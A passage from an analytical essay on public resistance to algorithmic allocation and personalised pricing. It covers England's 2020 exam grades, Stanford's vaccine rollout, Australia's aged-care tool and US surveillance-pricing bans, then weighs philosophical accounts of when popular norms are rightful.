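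The reversal also had losers. Pupils whose teachers had predicted grades strictly now competed for university places with pupils whose teachers had been generous, with no formula to correct the difference. Ofqual had warned of this, and of unfairness to pupils in the years before and after, who would compete for some of the same places and jobs. Some candidates in 2020 had no teacher able to vouch for them and got no grade under either system. No event like results day brought these people together, and many could not have known that they had lost anything.

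### Stanford's first 5,000 doses

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, a Californian hospital group, used an algorithm to choose the first 5,000 employees to vaccinate against Covid-19. The algorithm picked seven of more than 1,300 residents, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2020). Residents are qualified doctors still training in a specialty, and many of them treated Covid patients.

Newser's *Stanford to doctors we messed up on vaccine distribution plan* reports that one of the residents' chiefs told them they had low priority because they were young and had no assigned "location" for the algorithm to use, since residents move between departments. If that is right, the rule treated a missing location much like a safe job. Government Technology reported that the hospital declined to discuss the method.

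On 18 December more than 200 residents and fellows (doctors in more advanced training) protested, some of them outside a door where the hospital was staging a photo opportunity of the first injections. One sign, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stanford ‘neglecting its front-line workers’ in COVID-19 vaccine rollout, doctors say* (2020), read "I saw 16 Covid patients in the last 24 hours" and added that this was more than double the number of residents getting the vaccine. That same week, the hospital had asked residents to volunteer for intensive care. One told reporters that "we were promised, multiple times" a place in the first wave, according to The Hill's *Stanford doctors hold protest over university’s vaccine rollout plan* (2020). In their letter to the hospital's leaders, they also complained that senior staff who had worked remotely since March were on the list, Gizmodo Australia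 reported.

The residents were right that they were more likely to catch the virus, but there was good reason to count age, because older staff were more likely to die if infected. Suppose, for illustration, that a 30-year-old resident had a 20 per cent chance of infection that winter and a 0.02 per cent chance of dying if infected, while a 64-year-old colleague working from home had chances of 2 per cent and 1 per cent. The resident's overall chance of dying of Covid would be 0.004 per cent and the colleague's 0.02 per cent, five times as high. A rule meant only to prevent deaths among staff might well put the colleague first.

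The residents' case therefore rested both on their own chance of dying and on the risk to patients, since doctors who fall ill cannot treat patients and may infect them. The hospital was also asking residents to face a danger that it was not asking of people at home, and they thought it owed them something in return.

The hospital apologised the same day. Within a week it had a new method that gave more weight to exposure to Covid-19 at work, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). Until more doses arrived, the change made some staff wait longer, presumably including some older ones. They may have agreed with it, or found it awkward to argue with a doctor who had just come from a Covid ward.

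### Home care in Australia

Since July 2024 Australia has used a questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much government-funded care older people get. An assessor visits and fills it in, and a rules-based algorithm turns the answers into a funding level. A second algorithm sets the person's priority. Assessors lost the power to override the results when a new programme, Support at Home, began on 1 November 2025. Senator David Pocock asked officials the question that gave The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* its title.

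One petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, comes from the partner of someone with a brain tumour who relies on physiotherapy to keep walking. After a reassessment, the new funding covered a fraction of the previous support, and the couple could not pay the difference from a pension. The petition appeals first to need but also mentions that older Australians paid into the health system all their lives. It asks that a qualified professional verify every assessment and that the process be open enough for families to challenge the result.

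The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the federal government, largely supported these procedural demands in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found the department had administered the system unreasonably. The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box" and wanted officials to be able to replace a clinically inappropriate result. The department replied that funding is limited and that a standard method distributes it consistently. It also cited 22,000 trials of the questions in 2023, though these involved an earlier version of the tool.

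Nobody has established how often the tool is wrong, and the Ombudsman did not test this. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers changed or set aside 132 decisions and upheld 92. That is a poor record for the original decisions, but people with strong cases are the most likely to ask for a review. An analysis in Aged Care Insite suggests that the algorithm may systematically award less than experts would, which would be more serious than scattered errors.

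The petition's most shocking figure is that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care they had already qualified for. But those deaths came before assessors lost their power to override, so the main cause must be something else, most obviously a shortage of care. If assessors could award more care but the budget stayed the same, some people would get the help they need and others would wait longer. *Aged care single assessment system*, a report by Australia's national auditor (ANAO), counts about 113,150 people still waiting for an assessment in October 2025. They had no result to appeal against, so a campaign about bad results could easily overlook them.

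In July 2026 the government agreed to let assessment organisations refer some complex cases to a higher official. It expects referrals to start in January 2027. The Senate passed a bill, pushed by opposition parties, to restore the override, but the government has blocked it in the lower house. In November a Senate committee also called for the override to be restored (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*).

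### The algorithm, its criteria or the result

At Stanford the protesters mostly rejected the criteria. They had worked under the hospital's plan until they saw its results, and the hospital responded to the protest by changing the weights. The protesters acted partly out of self-interest, but their letter also asked the hospital to consider nurses, therapists and janitors, according to SorryWatch.

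The Australian campaign objects mainly to the algorithm's decision being final. An override would keep the questionnaire and scoring but let someone who had met the applicant correct the result. Helping to design a tool evidently does not guarantee that people will accept the version that is later built. HelloCare (2026) reports that Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the system the government introduced a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions.

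The protests in England are harder to interpret. Exam boards also use statistical predictions in ordinary years to help set grade boundaries, but each pupil's own exam paper then decides the grade. This suggests that the pupils objected to being graded on their schools' records instead of their own work. Yet in Ofqual's consultation, 89 per cent of respondents had agreed with the aims of the grading plan, and 54 per cent had agreed with giving statistics more weight than teachers' grades. Respondents chose to take part and may not have been typical, but the large protests came only after pupils had seen their grades.

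The terms of the reversal also suggest that results mattered. The process had raised almost 16,000 grades above the teachers' predictions, and pupils kept them. If it was wrong to judge anyone by their school's past, those grades should have been withdrawn too. Keeping them was sensible, because withdrawing them would have been cruel and helped no one, but it meant that the settlement gave pupils better grades without consistently applying the principle of individual merit.

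### One moral economy or several

The pupils appealed to merit, the residents to the danger they faced, and the Australian petitioners to need. People can believe in all three principles because they apply them to different goods. Hardly anyone thinks that grades should depend on need, or home care on academic merit. Likewise, the Canadians who preferred a queue for football tickets might not want one for vaccines.

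The harder conflicts arise within a single good, where people could agree completely on which standard applies and still disagree about who should come first. Merit supports Maya's complaint against the formula, but it equally supports the complaint of a pupil whose teacher marked strictly against the teachers' grades that replaced it. Risk could mean the chance of catching a disease or of dying from it. Need supports both a larger package for someone with a brain tumour and a shorter wait for someone with no package.

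The protesters' complaints about procedure were more alike. Each group thought an institution had used a poor substitute for facts known to someone nearby, whether a teacher, a colleague on the ward or an assessor in the living room. Each also wanted an official who could look at the facts and answer for the decision. A Warwickshire magistrate gave colliers something similar in 1766 when he went with them to look for hoarded cheese. People who would disagree about the allocation itself can unite behind this demand, but meeting it doesn't provide more doses or carers.

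All three cases meet most of Thompson's conditions. Vaccines and home care were necessities in short supply. Grades were not a necessity, and the government could award as many as it liked, though university places remained limited. People could point to an established practice or a promise: exams, the first wave of vaccinations, or an assessor's judgement. Stanford acknowledged its duty at once, while the Australian government has accepted only part of what campaigners demand. Statisticians in England, the press at Stanford, and the Ombudsman and senators in Australia provided outside support.

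The cases differed most in how easily people could act together. Pupils got their results on the same morning, and residents worked in the same hospital. Older people who need help at home are scattered and often cannot march, so relatives and politicians have had to campaign for them. That may be one reason the English protest succeeded in four days while the Australian one has lasted more than a year. Cost is probably another, since awarding higher grades costs a government almost nothing, while more hours of care have to be paid for.

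## Laws against surveillance pricing as evidence of what the public accepts

The Oxfordshire crowd that took dealers' corn in 1693 claimed to be enforcing the law. Critics of personalised pricing had few laws to appeal to before 2025, so they have been persuading legislatures to write some. To pass a law, most legislators must agree on which price differences are wrong and which to exempt. A statute is therefore more specific evidence of what the public accepts than most polls, though legislators may have listened to lobbyists more than to voters.

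### From a label to a ban

New York State's first law on surveillance pricing, in force since 10 November 2025, requires a business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, according to *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The National Retail Federation, a trade association, challenged the law under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A federal district court rejected the challenge, according to another law firm, Loeb & Loeb. The case was about what a government may make companies say, so it does not show what shoppers think of personalized prices.

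Someone who sees the label beside a $12 umbrella learns that her data affected the price, but not whether it raised or lowered the price or what her neighbour would pay. The law also requires the label on most personalised discounts, since its only exception for lower prices covers existing subscribers.

In June 2026 the legislature voted to replace the label with a ban, the One Fair Price Act. O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026) gives the votes as 39 to 21 in the Senate and 100 to 42 in the Assembly. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9349-B* (2025) forbids businesses to use an algorithm and personal data to offer different customers different prices for the same thing, or to collect or share data for that purpose. A court could impose up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, and order the business to compensate customers.

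The bill does not restrict surge pricing. A ride company may still use a passenger's knowingly shared location to calculate the length of the trip or assess local supply and demand. Wilson Sonsini's summary mentions a duty to disclose dynamic pricing, but the bill defines the term without imposing that duty.

Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to act on the bill, and had not signed it by mid-November. The law firm Clark Hill (2026) predicted in June that she would wait until after the November election and then have the bill modified before signing. Smalley reports that supporters worry she will weaken it.

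### Other cities, other states and the FTC

In October 2026, Seattle became the first American city to ban surveillance pricing. The New York City Council followed on 12 November, passing a bill that defines the practice much as the state does. The bill would let the city's consumer department fine a business up to $1,000 per violation. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote, but intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, lists it as awaiting his signature.

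EPIC, a privacy group that campaigned for New York City's bill, notes in *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing* that Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey already have bans on the practice. The state bans focus on food. Maryland's was the first and covers food retailers and delivery services, but activists complained that its loopholes made it almost useless.

California came close to a much broader law. Its first bill, in 2025, began as a ban for every kind of business and let consumers sue for up to $12,500 per violation. The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *AB 2564* (2026), an analysis of the second bill, records that the state Senate limited the first to grocery shops and left enforcement to public prosecutors before its author shelved it. The second bill covered goods from nearly all retailers. According to LegiScan's *CA AB2564* (2026), it passed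 the Assembly by 42 to 21 and the Senate by 22 to 14. In each house it received one vote more than it needed. But the Assembly had to approve the Senate's changes by midnight on 31 August, and it did not vote in time. Gizmodo's *California’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom’s Desk* reports that the California Retailers Association celebrated the outcome.

The FTC has so far preferred disclosure. Its draft policy statement of August 2026 is based on shoppers' expectation that everyone pays the same price. On that view, a seller that personalizes prices misleads shoppers unless it tells them. In *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged the agency to "go beyond disclosure" and limit how businesses use personal data.

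A rule based on what people expect is also fragile, because expectations can change, whereas a ban does not depend on them. If every shop disclosed its personalized prices for ten years, people would stop expecting a common price, and a shop that didn't disclose them would no longer mislead anybody.

### What stays lawful

All the broad bills exempt familiar discounts. New York's state bill allows lower prices for members of a loyalty scheme and for groups such as veterans, pensioners and teachers, if customers identify themselves and the shop does not infer their status from other data. A shop may also base a discount on a customer's past purchases from it, if it discloses this and does not combine the purchase record with other data. It must offer each discount to everyone who meets the published conditions.

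California's list of exemptions grew as the bill moved through the legislature. The August version, which GovBuddy's *AB 2564* (2026) reproduces, had seven exemptions for discounts, including one for customers who start to cancel a subscription. The table applies the two bills to some common practices.

| Practice | New York State's bill | California's failed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty discount on published terms | Lawful | Lawful |
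| Discount for veterans or students | Lawful | Lawful |
| Discount for a first-time customer | Lawful | Lawful |
| Discount on an item left in an online basket | Probably banned | Lawful |
| Lower price because software infers a low income | Banned | Banned |
| Prices that vary at random between shoppers | Lawful unless the test uses personal data | Banned |

The last row matters because the Instacart tests did much to start the campaign. Groundwork Collaborative's *Groundwork Celebrates Passage of New York’s One Fair Price Act* (2026) linked the state's vote to the group's "blockbuster investigation" of Instacart. Instacart maintained that its prices varied at random, and if they did, New York's ban might not have stopped the tests. A court might still apply the ban, because keeping a shopper in the same test group between visits means recognising her phone, and the bill counts data linked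 to a device as personal. California's drafters avoided this uncertainty by banning random variation too.

The exemptions also allow some practices that shoppers might dislike. In New York, the pharmacy in the FTC staff's example could probably keep saving its discount codes for customers it might lose if it published the rule. In California, a subscriber who had paid on time for ten years would pay full price while a neighbour who clicked "cancel" got an offer. Consumer Reports (2026) supported New York's bill but wanted tighter limits on profiling customers by their purchases.

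The bans also depend on the use of a computer. New York's law covers only prices set at least partly by an algorithm, so the landlord in the Canadian survey, who raised the rent because he knew his tenant was unlikely to move, would not break it if he worked out the increase in his head. California's bill likewise left room for negotiated prices, although a salesman who sizes up a customer is also personalising the price. Legislators seem to have aimed at the method that worried people in 2026, while the survey respondents were judging how the landlord used what he knew.

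### Two dollars off or two dollars added

Suppose a café sells 100 lunches a day at $10, with $2 off for the 40 customers who are members. It takes in 60 × $10 + 40 × $8, or $920. If it instead advertised lunch at $8 and had its till add $2 for the 60 nonmembers, each customer would pay the same as before and the café would still take in $920.

New York's bill exempts only reductions, so it would allow the first scheme if its terms were published and ban the second. The bill measures a reduction against what the seller normally charges, which it calls the "reference price", the term Kahneman and colleagues used. It defines this as a price openly offered to the public for "a reasonably substantial and recent period of time". A café that had always charged $8 could not put up a $10 sign on Monday and call $8 a members' discount. By the following spring it probably could, once people had come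 to regard $10 as normal. The survey respondents' sense of fairness allowed prices to ratchet upwards in much the same way.

Still, a shop that can only give discounts can't charge anyone more than its public price, which is a good reason to treat discounts more leniently. When the California senator Catherine Blakespear spoke for her state's bill, she imagined a new father searching online for a baby thermometer late at night. If the shop's public price is $10 and it can only give discounts, he pays at most $10. If the public price is $8 and the shop can add to it, he might pay $14 because his searches suggest that he is desperate.

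A seller could get around this protection by setting the ceiling very high. To charge three shoppers $8, $10 and $14, it could advertise the thermometer at $14 and send the first two discounts of $6 and $4. Blakespear warned of prices that companies inflate and then "artificially" discount. New York's bill makes this harder by requiring that the shop has openly offered the $14 price and that the discounts have published conditions that apply to everyone. A shop would have trouble publishing a condition that separated worried parents from calm ones. But the bill does not require that anybody ever paid $14, so a seller could still display a price that it meant almost no one to pay.

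The surcharge is better than the discount for customers who want privacy. A customer who refuses to tell the café anything pays $10 under the discount scheme, but $8 if the café instead adds $2 only when its records identify someone as a good target. Someone who mainly objects to surveillance should therefore worry about discounts too, because they make customers pay for privacy. California's existing privacy law lets a business charge people different prices according to how much their data is worth to it, which the Judiciary Committee's analysis described as a loophole.

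The café's two schemes differ only in wording, since the same people pay the same amounts. The exempt discounts are fairer than secret personal pricing because of the conditions attached to them, above all the public ceiling and published terms. If the café published its $2 surcharge with the same care, its customers would have no more to complain about than they do with the discount, but New York would still ban the surcharge. That is a defect in the rule, though perhaps a tolerable one, because a seller willing to publish its terms can call the lower price a discount.

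### The case against the bans

Business groups mostly argued that the bans would take away discounts. The Partnership for New York City's *Partnership Testimony on Int. 891* (2026), from an association of large employers, strongly opposed the city's bill. The technology trade group NetChoice (2026) objected that the bill's definition was broad enough to cover everyday personalised discounts, and that separate rules for each city would cause confusion. In PYMNTS's *New York Governor Weighs Signing Ban on Surveillance Pricing*, Drew Ambrogi of the Chamber of Progress, another technology group, called the state bill "a ban on savings" that made it illegal to offer someone a coupon.

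That misdescribes the bill, because shops could still offer coupons to the public, to members and to past customers. But the bill would ban some coupons that people like, such as one for a shopper whose browsing suggests she is hesitating over the price. NetChoice is also right that businesses would face different rules in different places, as the table's rows on online baskets and random prices show. However, the title of its testimony, "A Bill Banning Dynamic Pricing", does not describe the bill that the Council passed.

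Economists have a more serious objection, that requiring a single price can raise what some shoppers pay without lowering what others pay. With personal prices, the hypothetical umbrella shop charged the first shopper $10 and the second, who rarely compares prices, $12. If the law makes it charge both the same, its estimates for the two shoppers put its expected profit at $7.40 if it charges $10 and $8.40 if it charges $12, so it charges $12. The first shopper now pays $2 more or goes without an umbrella, and the second still pays $12.

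The result depends on the numbers. If the second shopper's chance of buying at $12 were 70 per cent instead of 90, the shop would expect $7.20 from charging both $12 and $7.40 from charging both $10. It would choose $10, and the ban would save the second shopper $2 without costing the first anything. A legislature cannot know in advance which case is more common. In the ZipRecruiter experiment, most customers did better with personal prices than with the most profitable single price, although customers as a whole did worse. New York's bill would not cover ZipRecruiter's prices, because it protects only people buying for personal, family or household use.

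The exemptions partly address the economists' objection. The umbrella shop could advertise a price of $12 and take $2 off for anyone who joined its mailing list. The first shopper, who watches prices, would probably join, and the second might not bother. The shop would then charge the same two prices as before without guessing anything about either shopper. The discount would not help a poor person who had no time to look for it, or work for goods that people buy only once in an emergency.

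Opponents can also point to existing laws. California's Judiciary Committee cites a $5 million settlement that Target paid in 2022 over claims that its app raised prices when customers entered a shop's car park. Prosecutors obtained it without a special statute. But they could act only because somebody had noticed the price change, and they could not have used laws against deception if Target had announced the practice.

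### What a vote reveals

Industry's arguments may be the best evidence of a shared norm in these debates. The groups that opposed the bills defended discounts, but did not claim that companies had a right to use what they knew about someone to charge that person more. Rachel Michelin, who heads the California Retailers Association, conceded that if sellers use personal information "to unfairly charge a consumer more, California should address it". The word "unfairly" is open to interpretation, and a lobbyist has reasons to sound agreeable. Still, lobbyists usually concede what they think they cannot win, and Michelin evidently thought that few legislators would defend a surcharge.

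The votes are harder to interpret. Politicians from both parties have condemned surveillance pricing, including the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who called it "one of the biggest scams in American history". In New York City, 90 per cent of the council members who voted supported the ban, but the council speaker, Julie Menin, sponsored the bill, and members have reasons to please a speaker. The majorities in the two state legislatures were smaller, between about 61 and 70 per cent of those voting.

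Organised groups played a large part in these bills. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, made the state's bill a priority, and a coalition that included several unions and AARP, which represents older Americans, lobbied for it. Consumer Reports and two other campaign groups sponsored California's bill. Some supporters also had aims that had little to do with fair prices. Another bill in the New York State Legislature would have had lawmakers declare that personalised pricing will eliminate "numerous jobs". Shop workers' unions could support a ban to protect jobs even if they thought personalised prices were fair.

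Legislators were also acting on thin evidence. The California committee's analysis called surveillance pricing "pervasive" and reported that over 250 businesses had adopted systems capable of it. That figure came from FTC staff, who had counted the clients of pricing firms, some of whom may have bought only sales forecasts. The New York City Council (2026) contradicted the committee's description when it proposed to act "before these practices become widespread". Voters knew even less than legislators, and people in focus groups held for the American Economic Liberties Project had barely heard of surveillance pricing until someone explained it.

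Low public knowledge does not mean that legislators invented the norm, because people can have firm views about conduct they have never encountered, as the Canadians did when an interviewer described the landlord. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told Smalley that shoppers had always had the advantage of being "essentially anonymous when the price is set", and that sellers were taking it away. Many shoppers would recognise that custom even if they had never had to defend it. Andrea Stewart-Cousins, who leads the New York Senate's Democrats, was less definite. In a report by the public broadcaster BTPM (2026), she worried about "different prices to different people based on — what? We're not sure." Her objection might disappear if the seller gave a good reason for the differences.

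Failed bills are weak evidence that the public accepts a practice. A majority in each house of California's legislature voted for the ban, which then ran out of time. A separate New York bill for grocery shops and pharmacies, which would have restricted electronic shelf labels, passed the Senate but stalled in the Assembly, according to *New York grocery pricing bill faces renewed push after stalling in Assembly* (2026). Its sponsor, Michaelle Solages, plans to try again. Hochul's delay is slightly stronger evidence, because she could have signed the ban before the election if she had expected it to win her many votes, though New York's governors often leave bills until the end of the year.

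Laws can also create the opinions they seem to reflect, as the magistrates' posters about forestalling may have done in 1766. A label on every personal price might turn people against such prices, or might make them seem normal. To find out, a pollster could ask people in New York and in a neighbouring state without a ban about the landlord and umbrella stories, once now and once in five years. If opposition grew only in New York, the law would probably be part of the cause.

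Lawmakers gave necessity more weight than survey respondents did. Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey all concentrated on food, and California's Senate narrowed the state's 2025 bill to groceries. But sellers of other goods may simply have lobbied harder. Supply was not short in the markets that worried legislators most, and New York's bill expressly protects prices that respond to local shortages. Drafters found the custom of a public price clear enough to define, and the retailers' concession suggests that some sellers accept a duty not to exploit what they know about customers. The public's claim had official backing wherever a bill became law.

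Shoppers' ability to see a common price and act on it depends more on the laws' details. A reference price that shops had to offer openly would give shoppers something to compare with their own price, which New York's label does not. But New York's legislature removed a provision that would have let shoppers sue, so they would have to wait for the attorney general to act, whereas Thompson's crowds enforced the old market's rules themselves. In *NY’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026), the American Economic Liberties Project asks Governor Hochul to restore the provision. New Jersey's law does let shoppers sue.

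## Whether what people enforce is what ought to be done

The votes in New York may well reflect a norm that most shoppers hold. Shoppers could all hold it and still be wrong, and a rule for AI systems based on it would then enforce a mistake. An argument that starts from what people enforce and ends with such a rule has four steps:

1. People enforce a limit on how sellers may set prices or institutions may allocate goods.
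2. They therefore believe that the limit is rightful.
3. The limit is therefore rightful.
4. AI systems that set prices or allocate goods should therefore respect it.

A crowd may insist on a price simply because it can get it, so inferring what people believe is right from what they enforce requires evidence about their motives. The sacks at Honiton and the answers of survey respondents who had nothing to gain provide some of that evidence.

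Even if a limit is rightful, it may not justify a rule for AI, because a rule can do more harm than the conduct it forbids. Rudeness is wrong, for example, but few people want a law against it. A company may also respect a limit, rightful or not, only to keep its customers, but it loses that reason once customers stop noticing whether it does.

The widest gap is between people believing that a limit is rightful and the limit actually being rightful. In 1740 David Hume complained that writers on morals moved from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. Thompson did not make that move. He plainly sympathised with the crowd, but explained in *Customs in Common* that he had only been distinguishing "two different sets of assumptions". He described his subject as working people's "expectations, traditions, and, indeed, superstitions", the last of which nobody has a duty to obey.

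### Expectations that people rely on

A British driver who borrowed money for a car while Uber was taking a fixed 25 per cent had planned around a practice that Uber created and profited from. When Uber replaced that rate, she still had the loan. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that if you lead someone to expect something, and have good reason to think she will lose heavily if it doesn't happen, you must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. Expectations can therefore create obligations because people rely on them, even if 25 per cent was not especially fair.

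The same reasoning supports a football fan who saved up for the World Cup based on the costs in FIFA's bid document. It gives much less support to the customer in the snow-shovel story, who probably made no plans that depended on a $15 shovel.

But people rely on bad practices too, as slave owners did when they borrowed against their plantations. People's reliance can also conflict. Dealers who had contracted to supply Manchester relied on shipping the same corn that people along the route relied on eating. The theory needs another principle to decide whose reliance counts, and that principle, more than reliance, would determine what ought to be enforced. Reliance also rarely justifies more than a warning or compensation. If Uber had announced its new system two years ahead and paid off drivers' loans, it would have met any duty arising from their reliance, but drivers could still have objected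 to unpredictable pay.

Governments have a separate reason to honour expectations. In 1800 Lord Kenyon defended the law against forestalling by arguing that when people knew they had a law to turn to, "it composed their minds" and removed the threat of insurrection. Thompson points out that this is an argument from reasons of state. It would justify keeping a useless law as long as people believed in it.

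### What a good means to the people who share it

The philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that justice depends on a society's beliefs. In his view, a society is just if it lives by its members' shared understandings of the goods they distribute. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, listed how Walzer thought modern Americans understood these goods should be distributed: medicine by need, honours by desert, higher education by talent, and wealth by skill and luck in the market. For Walzer, success with one good must not bring control of another, so a rich person may buy a yacht but not votes.

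Walzer's theory explains some reactions to pricing quite well. For example, many people think it is much worse for a hotel to charge a guest more because she is travelling to a funeral than because it is August, even if the extra charge is the same. The August price is based on demand for rooms, while the funeral price uses a fact about her family to gain an advantage in the market.

*Local Justice*, in the London Review of Books, explains that Walzer does not deny that some moral principles could apply to a society that rejects them, but he thinks principles of justice do not. Dworkin objected that on Walzer's theory a caste system is just wherever tradition accepts it. Walzer called that a "very partial" account of his views on caste, but left the matter for another occasion.

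Dworkin's main objection was that people do not share the meanings Walzer's argument depends on. The United States pays for some medical care for the old and the poor, but lets the rich buy much better care. Americans might see medicine as a need and be failing to live up to that view. They might see it as a market good with a few exceptions, or think the present mixture is right. This arrangement fits all three interpretations. Americans are just as divided about whether a ride should cost more at busy times.

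Walzer answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books that people who disagree within a tradition are disagreeing about something they share. He thought a social critic should work like a judge in a hard case, who looks for the principle behind a community's past decisions. Such a critic might notice that American shops have long posted their prices, served strangers without asking who they were, and given discounts to pensioners. She might conclude that sellers may favour some customers but may not exploit any, even though no shopkeeper ever wrote that principle down. By that principle, the landlord who raised the rent because his tenant did not want to move was wrong to do so, but a student discount would be acceptable.

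But another critic could point to car dealers, airlines and centuries of haggling, and conclude that American sellers have always charged what they could get. Dworkin wrote that in a divided society "the tradition runs out where the dispute begins." He replied that when two interpretations both fit much of the record, the judge he had described chooses the one closer to justice. Walzer could not do the same without admitting that justice is more than convention.

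Dworkin had the stronger argument in this exchange, though he accepted that nobody can distribute a good fairly without knowing what it means to the people who receive it. The complaint against Ofqual's formula makes sense only to someone who knows that an exam grade is supposed to reflect a pupil's own work. We can therefore use shared meanings to work out what a principle requires in a particular case, but not to decide which principles to accept.

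### Weighing judgements against principles

John Rawls gave popular judgements less authority, treating them as evidence about what is right that we may have to give up. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he called his method reflective equilibrium. You begin with your judgements about particular cases and look for principles that explain them. Where a judgement and a principle conflict, you revise whichever seems less secure, and you continue until they all fit together.

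Most people in the surveys condemn the shovel seller, so one might begin with the principle that a seller must not profit from a buyer's need. But that would also rule out selling a sandwich to a hungry person at an ordinary price. A better version is that a seller must not charge more because the buyer has nowhere else to go. This rules out the landlord's conduct but allows the sandwich sale. Canadians also disliked a surcharge on Saturday restaurant bookings, but this principle gives no reason to object to it. Since diners can eat elsewhere or come on a Tuesday, it seems reasonable to keep the principle and drop the objection.

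Rawls set aside judgements that people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The judgements in the Canadian survey do well by this standard, because the respondents were not buying a shovel. The pupils who demonstrated in Westminster do badly, since most wanted higher grades for themselves. Hungry rioters would fail on every count. They had a strong interest in cheap bread, but they also knew more about going without it than anyone who might have judged the matter calmly, which is a reason to apply the test with some care.

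People may also answer differently after hearing an argument, as they did when Elias and colleagues explained how high prices can attract supplies. The later answers are closer to considered judgements, but they fall short because the respondents had not read an equally good account of what happens to people who cannot afford the higher price. Answers that depend on whether a shop calls the same price difference a discount or a surcharge deserve even less weight.

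The most serious objection to the method came from Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, who argued that it might only put a person's prejudices in order. Someone brought up to believe in segregation could hold a perfectly consistent set of racist principles and judgements. Rawls partly answered this in his later writings by requiring people to also consider rival theories and the arguments for them. He also treated a few judgements, such as the injustice of racial discrimination, as provisional fixed points that any acceptable theory had to fit. Even so, two thoughtful people could follow the method to the end and still disagree.

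Rawls described reflective equilibrium as something one person might reach by reasoning, so an opinion poll is not one. Agreement among many people adds some evidence if they reached their views independently, but much less if they all read the same campaign page. Agreement between political opponents is more useful because they are unlikely to have learned their views from the same party. Ferguson, in *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation*, reports a study in which people across the political spectrum understood exploitation in much the same way, as the unjust use of power to secure unequal outcomes.

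### A presumption that reasons can defeat

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum starts from established norms but allows good reasons to override them. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she built on Walzer's spheres to argue that information should move according to the norms of the setting it came from. Applying a norm requires knowing whom the information is about, what it is, who sends it, who receives it, and on what terms. A patient who tells her doctor that she is pregnant expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not a shop that sells prams.

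Nissenbaum presumes that a new practice is wrong if it breaks an established norm. Its defenders can rebut this presumption by showing that the practice serves people's interests, moral and political values, and the purposes of the setting better than the old norm does.

A grocer who learns from past orders that a household has several children might reasonably suggest a larger bottle of milk. But a grocer who uses the same fact to raise the price of milk breaks the norm that a shop sets prices without knowing who is buying. The grocer would then have to justify the practice, perhaps by showing that poorer families pay less under it. Shoppers would not have to prove they had lost money, which they could rarely do because they cannot see one another's prices.

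Nissenbaum gives people's expectations more weight than Rawls does. She explains why in a passage from a later book, reproduced by the American university technology consortium Internet2. She writes that these expectations come partly from habit and convention, but also from people's confidence that the usual flows of information support important moral and political principles. A norm that rests on habit alone would therefore deserve little protection.

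*Trojan Horse*, a critique of her theory, describes it as perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science. Wide acceptance doesn't prove the theory correct, just as the rioters' agreement didn't prove that they were right.

One objection to the presumption is that it favours whatever norms already exist. Keeping women out of the professions was once an established norm, and reformers should not have had to carry the burden of proof. The best defence of the presumption is that many people have lived with an old practice and had the chance to find out what is wrong with it. This defence holds only if the people the practice hurt could complain and be heard, so a norm deserves a weaker presumption, or none, when they could not.

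Companies can also dispute what the relevant setting is. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy Why Meaning Matters*, Nissenbaum describes rival interests competing to have their own interpretation of "context" accepted. A shopper might think the setting is a grocery store, where everyone pays the price on the shelf. The company might reply that it is an app, where prices have varied for years. If the company's definition is accepted, the company will be judged by a norm that its own past conduct set.

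Some data may have no norms. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, discusses bare GPS coordinates, which seem to mean nothing on their own and so might fall outside the theory of contextual integrity. Few people have a view on whether a shop may record how they move a mouse, but most would have one on whether it may work out that they are desperate and charge them more. The older norm covers that use, however the shop found out.

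### Ice after a hurricane

Price gouging, or charging very high prices for essentials in an emergency, is a useful test of these ideas because most people condemn it and some philosophers think that is a mistake. The usual example comes from North Carolina, where Hurricane Fran left more than a million people around Raleigh without electricity in September 1996, and food and insulin began to spoil. Four young men in Goldsboro, an hour away, bought about a thousand bags of ice at $1.70 each, rented two freezer trucks, drove to Raleigh and sold the ice for more than $8 a bag. Their customers were reportedly angry but paid. The police confiscated the ice and fined the men under a state law against "unreasonably excessive" prices in a disaster.

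*The Ethics of Price Gouging* (Zwolinski 2008) rejected laws against gouging, the moral condemnation of it, and the idea that gougers must have bad characters. Its central argument, now known as the nonworseness claim, is that it is hard to see how helping both sides can be morally worse than helping neither. The men who sold ice in Raleigh had no duty to go there. Nobody would have blamed them for staying at home, though then nobody would have had their ice. Someone who would have paid $20 for a bag to save her insulin, and got it for $8, was $12 better off than if they had never come, and the men made a profit too.

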